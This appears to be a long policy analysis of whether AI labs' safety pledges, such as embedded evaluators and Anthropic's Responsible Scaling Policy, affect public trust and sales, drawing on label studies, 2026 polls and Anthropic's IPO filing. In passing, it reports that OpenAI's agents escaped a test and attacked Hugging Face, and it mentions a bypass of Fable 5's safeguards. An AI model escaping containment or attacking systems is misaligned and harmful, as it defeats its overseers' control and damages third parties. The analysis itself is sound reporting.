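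In the third experiment, the label helped as much when the system recommended songs as when it judged job applicants. An earlier study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), found that people cared more about labels when more was at stake. It surveyed 302 people chosen to resemble the Swiss population in age and gender. Each picked one use of AI with serious consequences (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one without (music, route planning or comparing prices), and rated both from 0 to 100 before and after the researchers introduced a label.

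With the label, trust rose by 9.1 points for the serious uses and 6.6 for the less serious ones, and willingness to use the system rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points. When asked where they would prefer to see a label, 63 percent chose the serious use and 22 percent the less serious one. But participants rated the same system twice, with the label introduced in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The less serious uses also started with higher ratings, which left less room to rise. The British experiment avoided the first problem by showing the label to only some participants, so its result deserves somewhat more weight. If stakes do matter, a lab's pledge would probably count for more with a hospital than with someone planning a holiday.

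The Swiss study used a real label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation, awards to digital services that meet 35 criteria. The foundation contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the study, but the researchers say they designed the study and analysed the results independently.

While 81 percent of participants preferred an AI system with the label, only 55 percent thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. The researchers also interviewed 12 people in depth. Some wanted to know how often a system was right, which the label didn't show, and worried that leaving this out would encourage blind trust. One called the label's criteria "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, as its designers intended. "Embedded evaluation" would probably confuse consumers at least as much.

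When Scharowski and colleagues asked survey participants who should award such a label, 49 percent named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and only 5 percent a company. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 people in the UK about one type of certifier each. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they would approve of it checking eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to pricing insurance.

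| Who certifies the AI | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial auditor | 4.19 |
| The company itself, against an industry standard | 4.17 |

Government certification did statistically significantly better than commercial auditing and self-certification. No other gap between individual certifiers was significant, but the two non-profit options together did significantly better than the two for-profit ones. The researchers chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so governments might do even better elsewhere. People preferred government certification in health and public safety, but in finance and social services, approval of the four certifiers didn't differ significantly.

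Participants approved of a commercial auditor about as much as they approved of a company vouching for itself. A lab that relies on a consulting firm, as Anthropic does with Accenture, may therefore impress the public no more than if it vouched for itself. Evaluation by a government institute such as AISI, or by a nonprofit such as METR, might win more approval. The researchers suspect that some participants didn't understand the difference between an outside auditor and a company's own declaration, even after reading an explanation. Many of the labs' customers probably wouldn't either.

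### From a label on an invented product to a lab's pledge

None of these four studies names a frontier lab or tests a pledge to admit evaluators. Their AI systems were imaginary, so participants had no opinion of the companies behind them. Blösser and Weihrauch removed the names of real certifiers after a pilot study, in case people already had feelings about them. People hearing a pledge from Meta or OpenAI would already have opinions of the company, formed over years.

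A label also means that experts have reached a result, in this case that they examined MyJob and were satisfied. Anthropic promised evaluators access, and they might publish something alarming. A customer who would trust a certified product has less reason to trust one that outsiders have only started to examine. Labels also apply to a single product, while embedded evaluation covers a whole company.

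The people in these studies also didn't have to accept a weaker model or wait longer for a new one in exchange for the label, and they had to think about the price only in Pfeuffer's study. Some weren't potential customers for the product they rated. For example, employers choose MyJob, not job applicants. None of the studies set out to test the managers who buy AI for companies, although a safety pledge should matter more to them than to consumers.

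People also may not do what they say they will. Scharowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that behaviour in imagined scenarios matches behaviour in real life. But the US government's ratings of real health plans persuaded very few retired federal employees to switch. A better test would offer purchasing managers two named models at their actual prices, vary who had evaluated each one and on what terms, and record which model they ordered. A lab could run a simpler version on its own website by showing its evaluators' findings to half of the visitors and counting how many in each half subscribed.

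### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the university ran itself, found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents favoured requiring companies to meet such standards even if this slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September.

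Other pollsters got similar answers. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published in July, the survey company Verasight reported that 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Gallup and SCSP, a think tank focused on technology and national security, also found majorities in favour of testing by independent experts.

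A lab can learn very little about its sales from these answers, because each question was about a rule for every company, which would give customers no reason to switch. Someone who wants the government to require independent testing may be happy to use ChatGPT in the meantime, and may even distrust a voluntary promise because it is voluntary. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, which may be why large majorities support competing goals. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent thought that safety should come before innovation, but 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China.

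Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, asking them to choose between safe and responsible AI development and keeping the US ahead of other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent put safe and responsible development first, while 23 percent thought staying ahead was more important. The poll asked about national policy, and respondents did not have to give up a better chatbot to choose safety.

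The trust questions are more relevant to a pledge, because a pledge matters only to buyers who expect the company to keep it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac ran the poll in the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, so neither promise had persuaded most people. A single poll can't show whether the promises increased trust at all.

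In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight, but 73 percent worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. At least 42 percent must therefore have been in both groups. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and many lacked confidence that the companies could regulate themselves.

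Verasight asked who people would trust more to decide if a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, the lab that has done most to present itself as careful. The other 56 percent didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The answers fit the British finding that people would rather have a government certify AI than the company that makes it. Respondents couldn't choose an independent evaluator, so the poll doesn't show whether they would have trusted one more than either. Forty-three percent thought that the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

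The poll that comes closest to comparing the labs took place in early May, four months before Anthropic's pledge. Veleonis, a consultancy on politics and public opinion, published it with the polling company co/efficient, and both firms sell help with the kind of problem the poll describes. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), the firms asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10 percent, and 59 percent chose none of the eight or weren't sure.

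Google's lead probably owes more to familiarity than to its safety promises, since voters also liked Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, whose products they had used for years. Net favorability, the share of positive views minus the share of negative ones, averaged +20 points for these four companies. It ranged from −20 to −42 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Amodei's net rating was −33, compared with −51 for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and −66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain some of the difference, but the survey had no question about why people disliked a company or executive.

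Voters can trust a company for qualities they cannot check. In the same survey, 34 percent named Apple as the company they trusted most on phone privacy, although very few of them could have inspected an iPhone's software. By May 2026 no AI company had a comparable reputation for responsibility, so a lab could still gain one by convincing people. That reputation might not bring in much money, though, because 60 percent of the voters surveyed said they used AI tools rarely or never, and a lab could win their trust without selling many more subscriptions.

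## Anthropic's sales as a test of whether buyers reward safety promises

Anthropic has built its public image on safety more than any other frontier lab, and its sales have grown rapidly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reported revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. The figures come from the company's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Until then it had published only run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

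Buyers may have chosen Anthropic because they trusted its promises, or because its models wrote the best code. Revenue alone doesn't show which, but if safety promises mattered much to buyers, a few events in 2026 should have changed Anthropic's sales.

### The argument that safety sells

The Economist argued, in an article republished by Mint (2025), that businesses want AI they can trust and that they respect Anthropic's efforts to understand why models go wrong. Early on, ethical concerns led the company to build tools for work rather than entertainment products, which might be addictive. Amodei called this choice "synergistic" with the safety mission. By mid-2025 businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The Economist added that companies also need the best models, and that Claude 4 could work alone for long periods.

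A business that wants trustworthy AI mostly wants a model that follows instructions and keeps its data private, and it may care very little about a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Avoiding entertainment products could have helped Anthropic even if no customer knew the reason. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, largely to its early focus on business customers. A rival could copy that focus without promising anything about safety.

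Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, makes a different argument in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026). The "superpower" is Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety, which he thinks gives the company licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government. That could be true even if no customer cared about safety.

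Thompson also has some sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. In April 2026 the company said its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very capable, so any buyers the warnings attracted may have wanted the capability.

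Amodei has stressed how much safety costs Anthropic. In October 2026 he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of steps that he called "very costly to us commercially". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the list included strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Defense Department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei had a reason to emphasise these sacrifices, because he was replying to someone who doubted the company's principles. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that the steps were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

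These costs don't contradict Amodei's hope that a careful lab can do well in business, because good models could earn back what the precautions lose. But that could happen even if the precautions themselves didn't attract customers. Costly steps can make later promises more believable, as warranties do, but a lab benefits only if buyers notice.

Anthropic struck a different tone with investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told them that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The same writer read the full filing for Mowshowitz and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. A company that knew its safety promises won customers would have good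 reason to tell investors. But lawyers tend to make these documents cautious, so the tone is only a hint about what Anthropic believes.

### What brought customers to Claude

Anthropic attributed its growth to rising demand for Claude, wider use by businesses and new products for complex tasks, such as the coding tool Claude Code, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Safety isn't among the reasons The Tribune lists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) also traced much of the growth to businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work.

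PitchBook, a financial data company, estimated in *Anthropic* (2026) that Claude Code had 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. It argued that customers had built the tool so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they wouldn't switch to a better rival model. Market share estimates deserve some caution, because Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that also publishes them, is an investor in Anthropic and profits when the company looks strong.

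In 2025 Anthropic's two largest customers each provided 12 percent of its revenue, or about $550 million, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic didn't name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants, according to 程's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). Both let their users choose between Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and others. If the guess is right, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year depended on programmers choosing Claude over other models, probably because it was good at fixing their code.

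Anthropic relied less on any one customer in 2026. None provided more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months, but the five largest together provided about a quarter, or roughly $8 billion. A decision by one of these five could therefore hide the effect of a pledge on hundreds of smaller customers.

Price doesn't explain the growth well, because many customers found Claude expensive. An early investor in Anthropic said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on it, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In the S-1, Anthropic warned that customers might cut their spending or switch to cheaper or open-source models. Customers who accepted the high price must have wanted something else, most likely Claude's ability to write software.

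Convenience also helped sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through accounts that businesses already have with them, so a company that buys its computing from Amazon may need only a few clicks to try it. The three companies bill the customer and keep a fee. These sales provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic paid such partners $2.7 billion more in fees than it had a year earlier.

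Anthropic's S-1 also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent as of September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after counting those who cut back or left. Those customers chose Claude before the events of 2026, so a promise made that year can't have first attracted them.

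The rate also doesn't show departures separately, so increased spending by the remaining customers can offset them. Suppose the group had originally spent $100, and half of its customers, accounting for half of that spending, had left in protest at a broken promise. The rest would have had to raise their spending from $50 to $900 to keep the rate at 900 percent. That seems unlikely, but a loss of 5 percent of customers would be easy to miss.

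### Revenue around the main events of 2026

The S-1 and a later amendment give revenue for the first three quarters of 2026. The first-quarter figure below is the half-year total minus second-quarter revenue.

| Months of 2026 | Revenue | Yearly equivalent | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | $19 billion | Dispute with the Defense Department; Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
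| April to June | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview, then releases Fable and has to switch it off |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic pledges to embed evaluators, then launches Claude Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic's revenue rose about two and a half times between the first and second quarters, but only 47 percent between the second and third. The events most relevant to safety promises happened in February, July and September.

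### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose, because those uses would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

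The dispute was about limits on use and did not involve outside evaluation. But it showed that Anthropic would keep a restriction when a powerful customer objected, which ought to impress buyers who wonder whether the company keeps its promises.

Federal agencies stopped buying because the president had ordered them to, so their withdrawal isn't evidence of what buyers prefer. Private customers had a choice. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't establish that customers left. But the company evidently thought its stand could lose it business.

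Public sympathy would show up first in downloads, since anyone can install or delete Claude in a minute for free. Its effect on revenue would be small. If individuals still provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, as they did in mid-2025, a 25 percent jump in their spending would raise the total by 5 percent. Anthropic put its revenue run rate at $14 billion on 12 February and at more than $30 billion on 6 April, so a 5 percent gain would not have been noticeable.

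A wave of downloads could still lead to workplace sales later. Anthropic told investors that people who like Claude bring it into their workplaces and "seed adoption" there, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Someone who installed Claude in February out of sympathy might have persuaded an employer to buy it by summer. By then Anthropic had released several new models, any of which could also explain the purchase.

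In June the government gave businesses a reason to worry about relying on Anthropic. After learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it ordered the company to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, the chief technology officer of an automation company, told ITPro that teams that had planned for any supplier to disappear barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

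The February and June conflicts had different causes, but a purchasing manager could reasonably treat both as signs that Anthropic's service might be interrupted. A lab's principles can therefore make it a less attractive supplier, even to customers who share those principles.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, mainly because it didn't want to stop while rivals carried on. If many customers had chosen Anthropic because of that promise, some should have left or bought less after it was removed.

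Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between 12 February and 6 April, a pace of about one doubling every seven weeks. AllMind calculates that the run rates Anthropic published rose about 47-fold over roughly sixteen months, or one doubling every three months, so growth was faster than usual in the weeks around the change. Anthropic published these run rates before filing its accounts, but the S-1 supports them, since first-quarter revenue works out at $19 billion a year, between the February and April run rates.

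The growth in sales rules out a large exodus, but dropping the promise may still have lost Anthropic some customers. If it had driven away customers worth 5 percent of the February run rate, Anthropic would have lost $0.7 billion a year while gaining more than $16 billion. The dispute with the Defense Department came in the same month as the policy change. The dispute may have attracted some people who admired Anthropic's principles while the policy change put off others, and the two effects can't be separated in the sales total.

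Customers may also have stayed because they had no better alternative. A buyer who wanted a promise to pause would have had to find another lab that offered one. Many others probably never heard of the change, or thought a pause was unlikely anyway. The model they were using had not changed.

Investors weren't deterred either. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in a round that closed on 12 February. On 28 May it announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. This funding is only indirect evidence about customers, but a wave of cancellations would have worried investors.

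*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, reports that SaferAI, an independent organisation that grades how labs manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 in October 2025. The lower grades did not stop Anthropic's growth, and its revenue in 2025 was about twelve times its 2024 level. But buyers who consult such grades would care most about how the labs compare, and a lab can lose points and still be ahead of its rivals.

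### The attack on Hugging Face

Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large investor in Anthropic, told The Economist in 2025 that the company's focus on safety would pay off when models one day went out of control. A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. If Mhatre was right, some of OpenAI's customers should have moved to Anthropic over the following weeks.

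Anthropic's growth instead slowed sharply in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz judged that the company had struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributed this to customers' dislike of three successive versions of Claude Opus, their concerns about how long Anthropic kept the data they sent to Fable, and how impressive GPT-6 Astra was. He also mentioned claims that summer is a slow season. Astra started reaching customers only on 3 September, so it can't account for the slowdown in July and August.

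The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had safety problems of its own. According to Hindustan Times, its filing described security failures involving four AI models. Buyers who followed the news might have concluded that neither lab was safe. A shortage of computing power may also have kept Anthropic from serving all the customers it could have won. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company spent an extra $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit into a $567 million loss. Even so, a highly publicised failure by its main rival didn't produce the surge that Mhatre had predicted.

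### The September pledge

Anthropic promised on 12 September to let evaluators work inside the company, and its growth sped up soon afterwards. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and the run rate on 30 September was $71 billion, so sales were rising only slowly by the end of the quarter. The run rate then rose 14 percent in one month, to $81 billion on 31 October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

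Some of the rise may come from the calendar, because October's extra day adds about 3 percent if Anthropic multiplies each month's revenue by twelve. Most of the rest probably came from Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI after Astra. Mowshowitz thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and expected it to bring an impressive fourth quarter, but he did not mention the pledge as a reason.

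Other events pushed sales in different directions. The appeals court upheld the "supply-chain risk" label that same month. Axios had reported in June that companies were growing uneasy about their AI bills, and they may still have been.

Even without these complications, September would be a poor test of whether a lab gains by promising more than its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge at once, so Anthropic was the only lab to have made it for almost no time. In the two-lab example, Lab A keeps its extra buyers only until Lab B copies it. Once both companies had promised embedded evaluators, a customer who cared about them had no reason to switch from OpenAI to Anthropic. So even if the two companies' shares of spending had not changed, the pledge could still have mattered to buyers.

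Google, Meta and xAI didn't commit in the same terms, so a better comparison would be between Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and these three on the other. If buyers reward the pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI should have gained customers from the others, with the largest gains among buyers who have to justify their choice of supplier, such as banks and hospitals. But both companies had also just released strong new models, which would produce a similar pattern.

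The timing is also a problem, because in the weeks after the pledge buyers could react only to an announcement, and large organisations often take months to choose a supplier. Businesses that already pay for Claude by usage might have responded sooner, since they could shift work to or from it within days. Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, as 程 points out, so they are free to do this.

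### Records that would settle the question

The evidence so far is consistent with buyers choosing models mainly for their abilities and largely ignoring changes in safety promises. It can't rule out a small group of buyers who care a great deal about these promises. Identifying them would require records of individual purchasing decisions, most of which the labs and their customers keep private.

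Contract clauses would show what customers asked for in writing. A customer who cares about outside evaluation could demand the right to see the results, or to cancel if the lab withdraws its evaluators. Anthropic's lawyers could count the contracts with such a clause and check how the number changed after February and September 2026. The contracts would also show the extra protections that Anthropic warned investors about. A clause that a customer insisted on, or paid more for, is much stronger evidence than a poll answer.

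Public bodies often score bidders on price, quality and other criteria. Researchers could test whether safety ever decides a sale by collecting a few hundred of these scorecards, removing the safety points from each, and counting how often the winner would change. For example, suppose a ministry awards up to 90 points for ability and price and up to 10 for outside evaluation. Lab A gets 72 and 9, for a total of 81, and Lab B gets 76 and 3, for a total of 79. Lab A wins, but Lab B would win without the evaluation points.

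**Switching records** from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell several labs' models, would show which customers moved work from one lab to another and when. Researchers could compare hospitals and banks with software startups in the weeks before and after a pledge. A better model should attract all of them, while a safety promise should matter more to the hospitals and banks. If those customers moved towards the lab that made the pledge and the startups didn't, the pledge would be the likelier cause. One pledge wouldn't be enough, because a model released around the same time might happen to be better at medical or financial work.

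Indexes built from company payments, such as the one from the payments firm Ramp, are easier to get and can show how many businesses pay each AI company each month. But a business that buys Claude through Amazon appears to be paying Amazon, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the big cloud companies. The indexes also don't record why a business switched.

Sales staff often write down why they won or lost a deal, but they may blame the price or the product when the customer didn't like the pitch. Customer interviews by someone outside the lab would be more reliable.

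Anthropic could answer part of the question itself by publishing how many customers left or cut their spending in the three months before and the three months after it dropped its promise to pause.

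## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which rivals copied and Anthropic later loosened

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included the promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026. The policy listed the safeguards Anthropic would need before it built or released models that could help cause a catastrophe. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents, and 16 companies had promised governments that they would have one. This spread is the best evidence for Amodei's hope that rivals would follow a careful lab. The policy's history also shows in detail how a lab can loosen its own promise.

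### The promise to pause

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level corresponded to a stage of model capability. For example, if a model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need level 3 safeguards. That meant filters to block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. If a model was about to reach a new stage before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. Anthropic called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

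Anthropic also committed early on to validate its safety measures publicly or have disinterested experts do so, and it restated this commitment in *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*.

In theory, a promise to pause is a good signal of a lab's safeguards, because a lab with poor safeguards would have to stop sooner and for longer than a lab with good ones. But Anthropic ran the tests and decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a lab facing an expensive pause has a strong reason to decide that its model hasn't.

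### How other labs came to have frameworks

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI graded its models from low to critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It pledged not to release a model that still scored high after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still scored critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which named "critical capability levels" at which the company would strengthen its security and release controls.

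Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the point at which a risk became intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below that point, they would not develop or release it at all, a commitment that had begun in one company's policy.

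By the Paris summit, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had promised safety plans, and it noted that its own came first. In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so at least four of the companies that promised plans had not published a comparable framework a year after the deadline. The deadline probably hurried some of the others, since Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

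METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most, like Anthropic's, had capability thresholds, tests to detect when a model reaches them, protection for model weights, limits on release, and conditions for stopping.

### Copying and other explanations

The order of events suggests that rivals copied Anthropic, but they had other reasons to write similar policies. Before its first AI safety summit, in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. The Seoul promise then set a deadline. The labs also drew on the same small group of people; Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders had come from OpenAI. Companies that hire from each other, consult the same evaluators and answer to the same officials may reach similar policies without copying. A blogger suggests in *Two Anthropics* that some of the likeness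 between the three labs' frameworks may be parallel development under similar regulatory pressure.

Competition for customers is a poor explanation for the early frameworks. In the two-lab example, Lab B copies a pledge to win back buyers it has lost. But Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was roughly $380 million, about a twelfth of its 2025 level, and the company was even smaller when OpenAI published its framework. Anthropic can't have won enough business from OpenAI through its safety policy by then to force a response.

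The blogger also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. If buyers cared much about safety policies, rivals should have more incentive, because a larger Anthropic would be taking more of their business. The prediction makes more sense if rivals copied for other reasons, such as looking responsible to officials. They might then dislike praising Anthropic's idea once it was winning their contracts.

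Anthropic probably influenced other companies largely through governments. Its example may have influenced OpenAI directly, since OpenAI's framework came before any government had set a deadline for one. For companies that published in 2025, the Seoul promise is the more obvious cause, but officials could ask for such a framework partly because two or three labs had shown what one looked like. Williams and Freund say the company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice that spells out what the European Union's AI Act requires.

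By late 2025 a company could write a safety framework without consulting Anthropic's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the European code, and secondarily on California's SB 53 and METR's own comparison of company policies. Anthropic itself published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. A company that publishes a framework because the law requires one is not matching a voluntary pledge, so the later frameworks provide little evidence for or against a race to the top.

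### How strong the copies were

SaferAI, which lowered Anthropic's grades in 2024 and 2025, has also scored the labs' frameworks against risk management in industries where failures kill people. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The copies were mostly weaker than the original, as one would expect where buyers can't compare pledges. But Anthropic's own score was low, and its two-point lead over OpenAI would have given customers almost no basis for choosing between them.

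SaferAI also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found at any of its peers. The typical company was furthest behind that standard on risk governance, which covers matters such as who is responsible for decisions:

| Part of risk management | All companies' best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risk | 54% | 21% |
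| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 28% | 17% |

Most companies scored low on governance, which is odd because they could have copied good practices from banks or airlines. Even a company that combined all its peers' best practices would score only 28 percent on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. The scores are also based on what companies wrote down, and a lab may be more or less careful in practice than its document suggests.

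### Clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards

From the start, in 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund describe how the second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened this exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

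Rivals adopted similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. If the rivals drew on Anthropic's framework, they may have drawn on its exception too, though each lab had its own obvious reason to want one.

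A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, blocking the same answer in Claude protects few people and annoys customers with innocent questions. But the lab that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether its rival's are good enough, and once one lab relaxes its safeguards, the others have more reason to do the same. An outside evaluator that had examined several labs, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report, could better judge whether a competitor was more dangerous.

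### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic revised its policy several times before it dropped the promise to pause, and it has continued to revise it since.

| Date | Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Allows six months between full assessments instead of three; adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research; widens the exception for reckless competitors |
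| March 2025 | 2.1 | Drops the promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Stops requiring level 3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | States that Anthropic may consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover |
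| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for models that could help make novel chemical or biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it has cut material from a public Risk Report; limits who must receive the uncut version |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and Anthropic gave reasons for the ones that loosened it. For the May 2025 change to insider security, for example, it argued that the danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the filters than from theft by an employee.

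Still, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need level 3 safeguards, eight days after that change. Two months before the release, it had also withdrawn its promise to have the level 4 tests ready by then. Anthropic did put the level 3 safeguards in place, which a lab that ignored its policy altogether would not have done. But both times, it loosened its requirements shortly before they would have applied.

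### What version 3.0 replaced the pause with

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its level 3 protections on its own. It moved the more demanding measures to a list of industry-wide recommendations, which it could not commit to following alone. One was security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing model weights, which the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4.

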